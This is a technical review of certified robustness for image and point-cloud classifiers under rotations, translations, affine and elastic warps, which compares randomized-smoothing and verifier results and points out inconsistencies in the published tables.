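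The surrogate approach looks more flexible because a neural network can learn to imitate almost any transformation, but Hao and colleagues did not test it on elastic warps. Their experiments cover pixelation and several kinds of blur, with certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 between 25% and 45%. The deterministic bounds of Ruoss and colleagues cover images that are already elastically warped when they reach the classifier, because their network adds no warp of its own.

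### Certifying the received image without the original

All the certified accuracies so far come from test images whose originals are available. Fischer and colleagues call the resulting guarantee distributional. If a classifier provably gets 70% of test images right under every rotation up to 10 degrees, it should get about the same share of new images right, including ones that an attacker has rotated. But nobody knows whether a particular new image belongs to the 70%.

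They contrast this with an individual guarantee, computed at the time of use from the received image alone. With pixel noise, the two guarantees are almost the same. If the received image is certified for all changes up to size r, and the attacker made a change of at most r, the original lies inside the certified region, so the classifier must give it the same class. This argument fails for rotation, because rotating the received image back does not restore the original.

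To fill this gap, a program computes a set of images that contains every possible original of the received image. Each received pixel is a weighted mean of four original pixels, with weights that depend on the unknown angle. The program solves this equation for one of the four and lets the other three take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an interval for that pixel's value. Several received pixels constrain the same original pixel, so the program intersects their intervals. In a worked example with angles between 23 and 26 degrees, the value of one original pixel must lie between 0.73 and 1. Repeating the calculation with the narrower intervals tightens them further. The program also divides the range of angles into small pieces and can discard any piece that gives an empty interval.

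The program then bounds the resampling error over all the remaining originals. On MNIST, with attacks of up to 10 degrees, the smoothed classifier was right on 82% of the attacked images, and for 81% the program certified that the original has the same class. For translations of up to one pixel, the figures were 75% and 59%. These certificates are the closest counterpart to those from pixel smoothing. However, Fischer and colleagues report results only for MNIST in their main experiments, and they describe the loss of precision in the inverse as a limitation.

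### The simulator defence

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge the weaker guarantee mostly in their appendix, where they call it "a more relaxed version of certification" than that of methods that compare predictions on transformed inputs. They defend it by pointing to attackers who can control the parameters of a simulator or generative model, such as the pose of a face, but cannot alter the finished image.

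The defence holds if the classifier can use the simulator too. If an attacker sets the angle of an object to φ, the smoothed classifier uses the simulator to render pictures at φ + ε and averages its outputs over them. The simulator renders each picture once from the underlying scene, so neither resampling nor composition causes an error. An engineer can therefore get a valid answer about whether a small change in the settings can flip the classification.

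It is less convincing for photographs. To compute the average in the theorem, the classifier would need the original photograph and the attacker's warp. But a classifier that has the original could classify it directly and ignore the warp. In the paper's formal attack, too, the classifier classifies the transformed image x′. If that classifier is the smoothed one and receives only x′, it must warp x′ again.

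A robot could tilt its camera by small random angles, take a picture at each and average the network's outputs. If the camera is mounted at a slight angle, the physical rotations add, and no picture has already been interpolated. The parameter certificate would then apply to a good approximation, but the robot would have to take many pictures.

### The comparison with rigid certificates

Alfarra and colleagues compare their results with those from *TSS*, from the method of Fischer and colleagues, and from two deterministic verifiers, but note that most of these are not directly comparable. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, they report 91.8% for their own method, 63.8% for *TSS* and 21.8% for Mohapatra and colleagues' verifier, Semantify-NN. On ImageNet, they report 39% for their method and 33% for *TSS*.

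Some of the quoted figures need correction. The published version of *TSS* reports 70.6% at 10 degrees on CIFAR-10 and 63.6% at 30 degrees. The comparison also gives DeepG 87.8% on CIFAR-10. This is probably a copying error, since 87.8% is DeepG's MNIST figure, and both Fischer and colleagues and *TSS* report 62.5% for CIFAR-10.

Alfarra and colleagues treat Semantify-NN as the only direct comparison to their own method, because in both the attacker chooses only the parameters. The guarantees still differ, because Semantify-NN uses a deterministic verifier on a network that adds no noise. Fischer and colleagues group this verifier with DeepG and *TSS*, whose certificates extend to warped inputs as a rate over the distribution.

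The next table compares the rotation results reported in each method's own paper. The ImageNet result from Fischer and colleagues holds only against randomly chosen rotations.

| Method | Certificate | MNIST, 50° | CIFAR-10, 10° | CIFAR-10, 30° | ImageNet, 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfarra and colleagues | Parameter | 95.5% (at 45°) | 91.8% | 88.8% | 36.8% |
| *TSS* | Warped image | 97.4% | 70.6% | 63.6% | 30.4% |
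| Hao and colleagues | Warped image | 95.7% | 65.6% | – | – |
| Fischer and colleagues | Warped image | 82% | 37% | 22% | 16% |

On MNIST, the stronger guarantee does not lower accuracy, and *TSS* has the higher accuracy over a slightly wider range. Handwritten digits remain legible under pixel noise. On CIFAR-10, accuracy differs by 21 percentage points at 10 degrees.

Most of the 21-point gap comes from the classifier, not from a loose proof. *TSS* attacked its own CIFAR-10 classifier with rotations of up to 10 degrees, and the classifier kept an accuracy of 76.4%. The certified accuracy of that classifier cannot exceed this figure, which is 15 points below the result of Alfarra and colleagues. The classifier is less accurate at least partly because it has to work under pixel noise, which it needs to cover resampling. The parameter certificate avoids that loss of accuracy by leaving the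 received image out of the guarantee.

The comparison reverses for translation, because whole-pixel shifts make a warped-image certificate easy to obtain. On CIFAR-10, *TSS* certifies 80.8% of images for shifts of up to 20 pixels, while the best network of Alfarra and colleagues reaches 26.6% at 19 pixels. The mirrored border probably helps *TSS* a great deal, since a 20-pixel shift would otherwise remove more than half of a CIFAR-10 image.

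The running times follow the same pattern. Alfarra and colleagues timed both methods on 100 CIFAR-10 images that both classify correctly:

| Warp | Alfarra and colleagues | *TSS* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 8.7 s | 27.2 s | 3 |
| Rotation | 12.4 s | 461.7 s | 37 |
| Scaling | 12.2 s | 942.9 s | 77 |

For translation, both methods sample around a single image. For rotation and scaling, *TSS* samples around hundreds of transformed images. With 556 angles and up to 10,000 copies of each, it can run the network up to about 5.6 million times, compared with about 100,000 times for parameter smoothing. The actual number is usually smaller, because *TSS* stops sampling at an angle once the radius is large enough and stops processing the image as soon as one angle fails. *TSS* therefore takes longer mostly because it provides a stronger guarantee.

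### Point clouds and rendered viewpoints

Point clouds need no interpolation, so the resampling error disappears. *3DeformRS* also describes certifying the parameters as equivalent to certifying the input, on the grounds that the networks use only the points' locations. This is correct for independent noise on every point. Each random shift stays with its point when an attacker moves that point, so the attacker's shift and the noise add exactly.

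Whether a parameter certificate covers an input that arrives already deformed depends on how the deformation's parameters combine when it is applied twice. A twist leaves each point's height z unchanged, so a second twist turns the point by an angle proportional to the same height, and the two parameters add. Parameters also add for translation, rotation about a fixed axis and the vertical shear in *3DeformRS*.

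Tapering fails it. The deformation multiplies a point's horizontal coordinates by 1 + kz, where k depends on two parameters a and b through k = a²/2 + b. Applying it twice gives

(1 + kz)(1 + k′z) = 1 + (k + k′)z + kk′z².

The last term does not belong to any single tapering. With a = 0 and b = 0.2 for both the attack and the noise, a point at height 1 moves outwards by a factor of 1.44, while the parameter certificate uses a factor of 1.4. The square of a causes a further mismatch. General affine deformations also have a mismatch, as they do for images, and so do rotations about several axes, because their order matters. In these cases the certificates in *3DeformRS* do not formally cover a point cloud that arrives deformed.

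This matters for the comparison in *3DeformRS* with 3DCertify, a deterministic verifier for point clouds. For a rotation of 3 degrees about the vertical axis, *3DeformRS* reports a certificate three times as large as 3DCertify's, computed 20 times faster. This comparison is fair because angles about one axis add and no interpolation is needed. For tapering, the same comparison would be between a parameter certificate and a warped-input certificate.

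For changes of viewpoint, the parameter certificate again depends on who controls the renderer. It holds if the classifier can render the object from viewpoints near the attacker's, because every picture then comes directly from the 3D model. A classifier that has only a single photograph cannot even approximate the viewpoint noise. It can rotate the photograph again and accept some blur, but it cannot produce the view from five degrees further round the object, because the photograph does not show the surfaces that would come into view.

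## What a wider family of warps costs

On CIFAR-10, the best average certified radius that Alfarra and colleagues plot is 14.4 pixels for translation smoothing and 14.6 pixels for full-field smoothing. These radii are not directly comparable, because the translation radius is the distance the whole picture may move, while the full-field radius is the norm of a field of 1,024 displacement vectors. A translation with a field norm of 14.6 pixels moves the picture by only 14.6/√1,024 = 0.46 pixels.

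A fair comparison has to apply each certificate to the same warp. Alfarra and colleagues seldom convert a radius from one family to another, so the converted figures here are calculated from their published tables. All the figures come from parameter certificates, which assume that the classifier can still warp the original image.

### A rotation inside the affine family

The affine certificate limits the norm of six parameters. For a rotation by θ, this norm is 2√2 sin(θ/2), which is 0.247 at 10 degrees and 0.732 at 30 degrees.

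The tables of Alfarra and colleagues do not include these exact radii. The best affine network has a certified accuracy of 85.50% at radius 0.2 and 77.11% at 0.3. Certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, so the value at 0.247 lies between these values. For 30 degrees, the entries on either side are 18.06% at 0.7 and 9.71% at 0.8.

The combined warps that they certify give two more points, at radii of 0.0651 and 0.503. Solving the formula for θ converts these radii to rotations of 2.6 and 20.5 degrees.

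| Rotation up to | Affine radius needed | Affine smoothing (converted) | Rotation-only smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6° | 0.065 | 91.3% | at least 91.8% |
| 10° | 0.247 | 77–86% | 91.8% |
| 20.5° | 0.503 | 50.4% | 89–92% |
| 30° | 0.732 | 10–18% | 88.8% |

The loss from certifying against the wider family increases sharply with the size of the warp. It is between 6 and 15 percentage points at 10 degrees, about 40 at 20.5 degrees, and more than 70 at 30 degrees. For very small rotations, the affine certificate may bring almost no loss.

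The steep fall comes from the noise that a large radius requires. At σ = 0.3, certifying a radius of 0.732 requires Φ⁻¹(pA) = 0.732/0.3 = 2.44, so the network must classify 99.3% of the noisy copies correctly. Besides rotating the copies, the noise shifts them by a typical 4.8 pixels along each axis, stretches or squeezes them by a typical 30%, and shears them, none of which a rotation-only network has to handle. With σ = 0.5, the network would need to classify only 92.8% of the copies correctly, but the typical shift would be 8 pixels, a quarter of the image width.

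### A translation of 4.8 pixels

In rescaled coordinates, a translation of 4.8 pixels on CIFAR-10 has length 4.8/16 = 0.3. Its affine norm is also 0.3, so the affine certificate covers it for 77.11% of test images.

Translation-only smoothing certifies 90.46% of images at 4 pixels and 88.80% at 5, so its figure at 4.8 pixels lies between these. The share certified for the wider family is therefore about 12 or 13 percentage points lower.

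In this example, the translation has the same length in both certificates and both use Gaussian noise, so at a given σ both networks need the same pA. The affine network has to reach it while four more warp parameters vary at random, which makes the images harder to recognise. Differences in training may add to the loss.

In return, the same 77.11% of images are safe against every other affine warp with a norm of up to 0.3. These include mixtures of a rotation and a translation, because the squares of the two norms add up. A rotation of 8 degrees has norm 0.197, which leaves room for a translation of

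√(0.3² − 0.197²) = 0.226,

or 3.6 pixels. The translation-only certificate covers no mixture of this kind, however small the angle.

The cosine family is harder to compare with the others because the unit of its coefficients is uncertain. If the cosines have height 1, a radius of 0.2 covers a translation of 3.2 pixels. Alfarra and colleagues state a certified accuracy of 80% at this radius, but the best entry in their appendix table is 69.5%. For the same translation, the affine network reaches 85.5% and the translation-only network at least 90.5%. The cosine family's two extra parameters therefore lower certified accuracy by about 5.5 points relative to the affine network if the stated figure is right, and by 16 if the table is. If the basis is orthonormal instead, the drop is much larger.

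### The same warps as full displacement fields

A translation by t pixels has a norm of t√(NM) when expressed as a displacement field. On a 32 × 32 image, a 2-pixel shift has a norm of 64 pixels, and a 4.8-pixel shift has a norm of 154 pixels.

Alfarra and colleagues misprint the expression for a 2-pixel translation as √(2NM) instead of 2√(NM). The error matters at the highest noise level they plot, σ = 14.4 pixels, where the sampling ceiling of 3.81σ is about 55 pixels. The printed expression equals 45, which implies that a 2-pixel translation could be certified for some images. The correct value is 64, which is above the ceiling, so it can't be certified for any image.

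For a rotation, a pixel at distance r from the centre moves by 2r sin(θ/2), so the norm is 2 sin(θ/2) times the square root of the sum of all r². The pixel centres lie at ±0.5, ±1.5 and so on up to ±15.5 along each axis. The squares of these 32 positions add up to 2,728. Each position occurs in 32 rows or columns, and there are two axes, so

Σr² = 2 × 32 × 2,728 = 174,592,

which has a square root of 417.8. A rotation by 10 degrees therefore has a norm of 0.1743 × 417.8 = 73 pixels, and one by 30 degrees has a norm of 216.

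Even a network that classified every noisy copy correctly at σ = 14.4 could certify only rotations up to 7.5 degrees and translations up to 1.7 pixels. Certifying rotations up to 10 degrees would require a σ of at least 73/3.81 = 19 pixels on every coordinate. At σ = 19, a pixel in the centre of the image would take its colour from outside the frame in about 64% of draws, and pixels near the edge even more often.

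What the networks can actually certify is much less. At a field radius of 10 pixels, the best full-field network has a certified accuracy of 42.35%. That radius covers translations up to 10/32 = 0.31 pixels. For rotations,

2 sin(θ/2) = 10/417.8 = 0.0239,

so θ is about 1.4 degrees. The affine certificate needs a radius of only 0.034 for the same rotation, and at least 91.3% of images have one. For this small warp, going from a single angle to six affine parameters costs almost nothing, while going on to the full field costs about 49 points.

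The average certified radii show a similar pattern. The next table lists the highest average that Alfarra and colleagues plot for each kind of smoothing on CIFAR-10, converted with the formulas above. The converted angles are approximate because the sine is not exactly linear.

| Smoothing over | Published average radius | As a rotation | As a translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation angle | 132° | 132° | not covered |
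| Two shifts | 14.4 pixels | not covered | 14.4 pixels |
| Six affine parameters | 0.46 | 19° | 7.4 pixels |
| Every displacement | 14.6 pixels | 2.0° | 0.46 pixels |

### One ball for smooth and rough fields

The full-field certificate depends only on the norm of the field, so its radius is the same in every direction. To cover a 2-pixel translation, which has a norm of 64 pixels here, it must also cover every other field with that norm. One such field leaves three quarters of the image unchanged and moves each of the 256 pixels in a 16 × 16 block by 4 pixels in its own direction, since 256 × 4² = 64². This isn't an elastic warp in the usual sense, and it could easily destroy the part of the image that identifies the object.

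Rough fields also make up nearly all of the ball. A field of norm 64 in a random direction in the 2,048-dimensional displacement space typically moves each pixel by 64/√2048 = 1.4 pixels along each axis, and the displacements of neighbouring pixels typically differ by 2 pixels along each axis. These displacements nearly cancel, so the average shift of the image is only about a sixteenth of a pixel. Translations form a two-dimensional subspace of this space, and affine warps form a six-dimensional one.

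A real network probably tolerates translations much longer than 0.3 pixels. The formula can't use this because its only information about the network is pA and pB, which are averages over noise in all 2,048 directions.

Durand and colleagues raise a similar objection to certificates for changes in pixel values. A large enough ball of pixel changes may contain every image that a camera movement can produce, but it does not account for the constraints that define the movement, so the bounds are too loose to prove much. Full-field smoothing is a better start because it measures movement instead of brightness, but its ball does not include the constraint that neighbouring pixels move together.

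The problem gets worse with resolution. A translation by a share s of the image width looks the same at any resolution, but on an N × N image it moves each pixel by sN, so its field norm is sN². If the noise is also a fixed share of the width, the ceiling on the radius grows only in proportion to N, so the limit on s shrinks as 1/N. On CIFAR-10, noise of 14.4 pixels (45% of the width) limits certified translations to 5.4% of the width. The same share of noise on an image 224 pixels wide would limit them to 0.8%.

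Other noise distributions are unlikely to remove this dependence on size. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a broad class of noise distributions that are independent and identical across d coordinates, the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) when p > 2. For p = ∞, where the norm is the largest change in any coordinate, this rate is 1/√d. A displacement field has d = 2N², so the certified shift per pixel, relative to the noise, shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, which is the rate in the example.

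Uniform noise does even worse. A 2-pixel translation to the right has an ℓ1 norm of 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 pixels, and the uniform certificate never exceeds λ. To certify this translation, the noise would have to range over at least 2,048 pixels in each direction, 64 times the image width.

The tables of Alfarra and colleagues do not isolate how much of the drop in certified robustness comes from the warp family, because smoothing over fewer parameters also changes the network and its training. Ruoss and colleagues come closer, because they verify one fixed network against several families. On CIFAR-10, with shifts of up to 0.3 pixels in each direction, exact verification certified 71% of images for their small network when neighbouring shifts could differ by at most 0.001 pixels, and 47% without that limit. For a somewhat larger network, the rate fell from 73% to 56%. Allowing rough fields therefore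 lowered the certified rate by 17 to 24 percentage points, even though no pixel moved by as much as half a pixel.

These losses are smaller than the 49-point gap between affine and full-field smoothing, partly because limiting each pixel's shift excludes the most extreme local changes.

*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also attributes small certified regions to high dimension, but its remedy for pixel smoothing has no easy counterpart for warps. It first removes image features that carry little information but that an attacker could exploit, then smooths in a lower-dimensional space. Parameter smoothing also reduces the dimension, but the classifier receives only an image, not a displacement field, so it can't remove the rough part of the field. An attacker can still use any field outside the family, and the certificate doesn't cover those fields.

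### The reply from generality

The high figures for rotation-only smoothing apply only to rotations. A rotation certificate would remain valid even if a one-pixel translation changed the model's answer on every test image. Ruoss and colleagues raise this objection to earlier certificates, which cover only fixed templates such as rotations, each a special case of a smooth displacement field.

With a separate network for each kind of warp, someone would have to know which warp had occurred to choose the right network, and none would cover a rotation combined with a shift. A single affine network that certifies 77% of images at radius 0.3 may therefore be more useful than two specialised networks that each certify about 90%.

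Recent results suggest that robustness to rotation often does not carry over to other camera movements. On CIFAR-10, Durand and colleagues verified 69% of images against roll, where the camera turns about its line of sight and the picture only rotates. They verified 10% against pitch, where the camera tips up or down, and 7% against yaw, where it turns sideways.

Some of this gap may come from the size of the movements. Their formula for yaw implies that a small turn by ψ radians moves a pixel at (x, y) by about

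(ψ(f + x²/f), ψxy/f),

where f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 32, which gives a CIFAR-10 image a field of view of 53 degrees. Adding up the squares over all pixels gives a norm of about 1,115ψ, or 19 pixels for a turn of one degree. A one-degree rotation of the picture has a norm of only 7 pixels. So a degree of yaw moves the pixels further than a degree of roll, and a lower verification rate is to be expected even from a network that treats all directions alike.

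Still, neither a rotation certificate nor an affine one formally covers any yaw, because yaw changes the perspective. The full-field certificate with a radius of 10 pixels covers yaw of up to about half a degree for this camera, along with every other warp within that radius, but it holds for only 42% of images.

A certificate could also combine a large warp of a known kind with a small one of any kind. Ruoss and colleagues suggest putting their bounds on pixel values into DeepG, the verifier for rotations and similar warps, but they did not test this. The combined proof would cover an image deformed slightly by a free-form field and then rotated by a larger angle. This would suit a tilted camera with an imperfect lens, where rotation accounts for most of the movement and the remaining distortion is small but hard to describe.

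## How the size and shape of the noise trade radius against accuracy

With Gaussian noise of strength σ, certifying a change of size r requires that the leading class win a share

pA ≥ Φ(r/σ)

of the noisy copies. That is 69% for r = σ/2, 84% for r = σ and 97.7% for r = 2σ. With uniform noise between −λ and λ, the requirement is pA ≥ 1/2 + r/(2λ). More noise lowers the bar, but it also makes each copy harder to recognise. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, describe the result for pixel noise: small radii call for little noise and large radii for a lot, so no single level does well at both.

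Alfarra and colleagues trained a separate network for each noise level and certified it at that level. Their tables therefore mix the effect of the noise with differences between training runs.

### Rotations, scalings and translations

Rotation noise costs very little. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent for five of the eight noise ranges.

| λ | 0° | 30° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
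| 54° | 93.1 | 87.8 | 0 |
| 90° | 91.5 | 88.3 | 0 |
| 126° | 90.6 | 88.2 | 80.9 |
| 162° | 88.1 | 86.7 | 82.2 |
| 180° | 43.3 | 33.8 | 18.6 |

Tripling the range from 54° to 162° lowers accuracy at radius zero by five points and triples the largest angle the formula can certify. Accuracy at 30° hardly changes until the last row, where it falls from 86.7% to 33.8%.

The noise itself can't explain that collapse, so either the 180° network's training failed or the row contains an error. Uniform noise over the full circle falls between −162° and 162° 90% of the time. Suppose someone ran the 162° network under this noise without retraining it. An image with a certified radius of 30° at λ = 162° has pA of at least 0.593. Even if the network misclassified every copy at the new angles, pA would be at least 0.9 × 0.593 = 0.53, which is above 0.5, so the smoothed classifier would still be right. This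 applies to 86.7% of the test images, twice the share that the 180° network classifies correctly. On MNIST, the 180° network reaches 94.6%.

The ImageNet row for λ = 90° has a different problem, because it lists certified accuracies of 24.2% at 120° and 17.0% at 180°, although the theorem certifies no radius above λ. The row's average radius of 73° is also too high for its entries. To produce it, the 17% of images certified at 180° would need radii averaging about 290° or more. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 90° could produce such radii, since it can certify up to 343°, but this explanation is a guess. The headline figure of 39% at 10° doesn't depend on this row, because the 108° network also reaches it. The 36.8% at 30° does come from this row, and the next-best network reaches 34.8%.

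Scaling behaves like rotation. Widening the noise from 10% to 70% lowers accuracy at radius zero from 93.9% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.0% to 45.0% on ImageNet. The MNIST network for 40% noise reaches only 92.8%, while the networks for 30% and 50% reach 98.0% and 99.0%. This dip suggests that a difference of a few points between adjacent noise levels may come from a single unlucky training run. The ImageNet accuracies are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests that they were measured on 500 images and have a standard error of about two points.

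For translations, more noise can help even at small radii. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 2 pixels rises from 89.9% with noise of 1.6 pixels to 92.6% with noise of 6.4 pixels. This is because the stronger noise lowers the share of copies that must agree at that radius from 89% to 62%, while a shifted photograph is nearly as easy to recognise as a centred one. On ImageNet, the strongest noise tested, 6.7 pixels, gives the best result at every listed radius, with one tie, so the best level may lie beyond the tested range.

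The translation tables don't quite match the headline results. The paper reports certified accuracy of 99.2% on MNIST and 48.2% on ImageNet at 5 pixels, but the best table entries at 4 pixels are 98.8% and 47.6%. Certified accuracy can't rise with the radius, so the 5-pixel figures should be no higher than those at 4 pixels.

### Affine and cosine warps

The trade between radius and accuracy is steeper when several parameters vary at once. At radius 0.1 on CIFAR-10, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers certified accuracy from 89.3% to 75.4% with affine noise and from 83.2% to 66.8% with cosine noise.

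These figures understate how much harder the images become, because the bar drops at the same time. At σ = 0.1, a radius of 0.1 requires 84% of the copies to agree. At σ = 0.5, it requires only 58%. To hold the requirement at 84%, one has to compare the entries where the radius equals σ:

| σ | Affine, radius 0.1 | Affine, radius σ | Cosine, radius 0.1 | Cosine, radius σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
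| 0.2 | 90.5 | 85.5 | 79.4 | 69.5 |
| 0.3 | 88.1 | 75.7 | 74.5 | 57.7 |
| 0.4 | 83.2 | 58.8 | 69.9 | 49.7 |
| 0.5 | 75.4 | 39.2 | 66.8 | 44.1 |

Under the strongest affine noise, the network correctly classifies at least 84% of the noisy copies for only 39% of the images. Under translation noise of the same strength (8 pixels), it does so for 83% of the images. So shifts alone cause little of the loss in accuracy, and most of it must come from stretching and shearing, or from their combination with shifts.

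The best noise level rises with the target radius. For affine warps on CIFAR-10, it is σ = 0.2 at radii up to 0.3, σ = 0.3 from 0.4 to 0.6, and σ = 0.5 from 0.7 on. At radius 0.7, the σ = 0.5 network certifies 18.1% of images and the σ = 0.2 network certifies 2.9%, but at radius 0.1 the σ = 0.2 network certifies 15 percentage points more than the σ = 0.5 network. Anyone deploying a single classifier has to choose between higher certified accuracy at small radii and at large ones.

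### Full-field noise and colour

Results differ most between datasets under full-field smoothing. The table gives certified accuracy at a field norm of 1 pixel and the average certified radius in pixels.

| σ | MNIST, 1 pixel | MNIST, average | CIFAR-10, 1 pixel | CIFAR-10, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.4% | 4.01 | 75.8% | 3.73 |
| 0.2 | 79.3% | 3.42 | 66.8% | 5.58 |
| 0.3 | 23.0% | 1.05 | 61.8% | 6.98 |
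| 0.5 | 13.0% | 0.70 | 56.2% | 9.67 |
| 0.9 | 11.5% | 1.26 | 50.7% | 14.61 |

At σ = 0.5, accuracy on MNIST is close to the 10% expected by chance. On CIFAR-10, usually the harder dataset, half the images are still classified correctly at σ = 0.9, where the noise on each coordinate has a standard deviation of 14.4 pixels in an image 32 pixels wide. Many of these classifications have more than a narrow majority, since 41.8% of the test images reach the 76% agreement among copies required for a radius of 10 pixels.

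Alfarra and colleagues noticed that some CIFAR-10 images had radii large enough to cover visible deformations. They believe this is because a network can tell colour images apart by colour as well as by texture, but they say this only about individual images and don't test it.

A calculation makes the explanation plausible. Each pixel takes its colour from a random place, so the average noisy copy is the original blurred with a Gaussian 14.4 pixels wide. Leaving aside the border, such a blur multiplies the height of a brightness wave of length L by

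exp(−2π²σ²/L²).

A wave as long as the image is wide keeps 1.8% of its height. Outlines and textures are finer than that, so they disappear. A wave twice as long keeps 37%, so a difference such as bright sky above dark ground partly survives. The mix of colours also survives, because a noisy copy is a random sample of the picture's own pixels. The classifier can therefore use little except colour and the coarsest layout, though nobody has measured how much each contributes. Repeating the experiment with greyscale photographs would show how much the classifier depends on colour.

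MNIST fits the explanation, since all its digits share the same black and white, but poor training probably also contributes to its collapse in accuracy, which weakens the evidence. At σ = 0.3, the noise on MNIST has a standard deviation of 4.2 pixels, and a pattern with a wavelength equal to the image width keeps 64% of its amplitude. That should preserve enough of a digit's coarse shape for accuracy above 23%.

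The MNIST averages also rise from 0.64 pixels at σ = 0.4 to 1.26 at σ = 0.9, while accuracy at 1 pixel falls from 15.8% to 11.5%. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) explain how this can happen in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proving that a classifier that always gives the same answer can reach any average radius, given enough samples. A program that answered "one" to every MNIST test image would be right on 11.35% of them. At σ = 0.9, it would have the maximum radius of 48 pixels on those images and an average of 5.4 pixels over the whole test set, which is higher than the average for any trained network in the table.

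They recommend publishing the distribution of pA instead. The certified accuracies, such as those compared at radius σ above, already give points on that distribution. The CIFAR-10 averages need the same caution. The average rises from 3.73 to 14.61 pixels, but it falls from 61% to 27% of the sampling ceiling, and certified accuracy at radius 1 falls by 25 points.

The program abstains when the leading class has no more than half of the votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this restriction lowers certified results the most at high noise, where votes scatter over many classes. The CIFAR-10 figures at high noise may therefore be too low.

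### A noise level for each image

Sun, Mao and Vechev let the noise level σ depend on the image. On CIFAR-10, they found that the σ giving the largest certified radius varies widely between images. One smoothed network chooses σ from a short list, and a second classifies the image using that σ. The proof requires the choice of σ to stay the same throughout the certified region, so the final radius is the smaller of the radius certified for that choice and the radius certified for the classification. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was higher than with earlier methods that adapt the noise, by 15.6% in relative terms at a pixel radius of 0.5 and by 20.0% at 0.75. Inference takes about 60% longer than with ordinary smoothing.

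Choosing the noise level is easier for a parameter certificate, because the theorem of Alfarra and colleagues holds the original image fixed and varies only the warp. A noise level computed from the original image therefore stays the same throughout the certified region. The program could try several levels on a small sample, pick one, and certify with fresh samples at that level, without needing a second radius. If it always picked well, one classifier would match the best network in the tables at every radius. This follows from the theorem, but the paper doesn't test it. A warped-image certificate would need the full method, because the noise level would depend on an image that the attacker has already altered.

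### Noise that favours some directions

Nothing in the theorem requires noise of equal strength in every direction. Let z be a list of m independent standard normal numbers and B a fixed matrix with one row for each of the 2NM displacement components. The program draws z and warps the image with the field

ε = Bz.

This is parameter smoothing with z as the parameters. With R̄ = ½(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), the corollary guarantees the answer for every field

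ψ = Bξ with ‖ξ‖₂ ≤ R̄.

The covariance matrix Σ = BBᵀ records how strongly the noise makes each pair of displacements vary together. If B is invertible, the condition becomes

√(ψᵀΣ⁻¹ψ) ≤ R̄.

These fields fill an ellipsoid. Along each of its axes, it extends R̄ times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction.

Full-field smoothing uses B = σI, where I is the identity matrix, so every displacement gets its own noise and the ellipsoid is a ball. Cosine smoothing uses a B with eight columns, each holding one cosine wave multiplied by σ. Its ellipsoid extends along those eight waves and has no thickness in the other 2,040 directions of a CIFAR-10 field. Affine smoothing uses six columns. Noise on a rotation angle doesn't fit the scheme, because the field is not a linear function of the angle.

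Certificates of this kind exist for pixel values. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) proves the ellipsoid formula but uses independent noise with a different variance for each pixel value. It chooses these variances separately for each image to maximise the volume of the certified region. *RANCER* (Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues, 2023) allows correlated noise. It tilts the ellipsoid using the directions in which the network's loss curves most, and reports better certified accuracy than *ANCER* on CIFAR-10.

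Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, extend the result to any invertible matrix and to other noise distributions. They test only independent noise. They warn that a full matrix is impractical for large images, since its size grows with the square of the number of values. This obstacle is smaller for displacement fields, because a program can blur a random field or add up cosine waves without constructing the matrix.

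If the matrix is not invertible, Hong and colleagues suggest adding a small amount to its diagonal. Applied to warps, this means adding a little independent noise to every pixel's displacement on top of the parameter noise, which gives the flat ellipsoid some thickness. Suppose the program shifts the whole CIFAR-10 image with noise of 4.8 pixels and also jitters every coordinate by 0.5 pixels. The certificate then covers a translation by t pixels combined with any field η for which

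(t/4.8)² + (‖η‖₂/0.5)² ≤ R̄².

With pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R̄ is 1.28. That allows a translation of 6.1 pixels with no other warp, or a translation of 4 pixels combined with an arbitrary displacement field of norm 0.49. This field is tiny, but a certificate for translations alone allows no arbitrary field. The jitter would lower pA somewhat, and only an experiment could show by how much.

### Blurred random displacements

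Smooth random fields lie between the ball and the flat ellipsoid, and people already use them to create extra training images. *NSegment* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual recipe, which draws an independent random shift for every pixel, multiplies it by a strength α and blurs the whole field with a Gaussian filter. Another recipe starts from a coarse grid. The version used for 3D U-Net, a network for medical scans, draws random vectors with a standard deviation of 4 on a grid with a spacing of 32 voxels and spreads them with B-splines, as quoted in Crayon's forum post *Apply a smooth dense deformation*. Both recipes have the form ε = Bz, where B contains the blur or the spline weights.

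The blur decides which fields the certificate favours. Suppose z is Gaussian, the filter has width b, and opposite edges of the image join up, which keeps the mathematics simple. Blurring reduces the standard deviation at each pixel from α to

s = α/(2b√π),

because neighbouring shifts partly cancel. It leaves a translation unchanged and multiplies a wave of length L by exp(−2π²b²/L²). The noise in the direction of that wave therefore has standard deviation α exp(−2π²b²/L²).

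If b = 4 pixels and s = 1.6 pixels, the weakest full-field noise that Alfarra and colleagues use on CIFAR-10, then α must be 22.7. The table compares the largest warps that 100,000 unanimous votes could certify.

| Displacement field | Independent noise | Blurred noise |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.19 pixels | 2.7 pixels |
| Wave, length 32 pixels | 0.27 pixels | 2.8 pixels |
| Wave, length 16 pixels | 0.27 pixels | 1.1 pixels |
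| Wave, length 8 pixels | 0.27 pixels | 0.03 pixels |
| One pixel alone | 6.1 pixels | practically 0 |

Blurring the noise increases the certified radius for smooth displacement fields, those with waves longer than about 11 pixels, and reduces it for rougher ones. These changes offset each other. At equal R̄, the sum of the squared half-lengths along all 2,048 axes of the ellipsoid is the same in both columns, because it depends only on the noise at each pixel.

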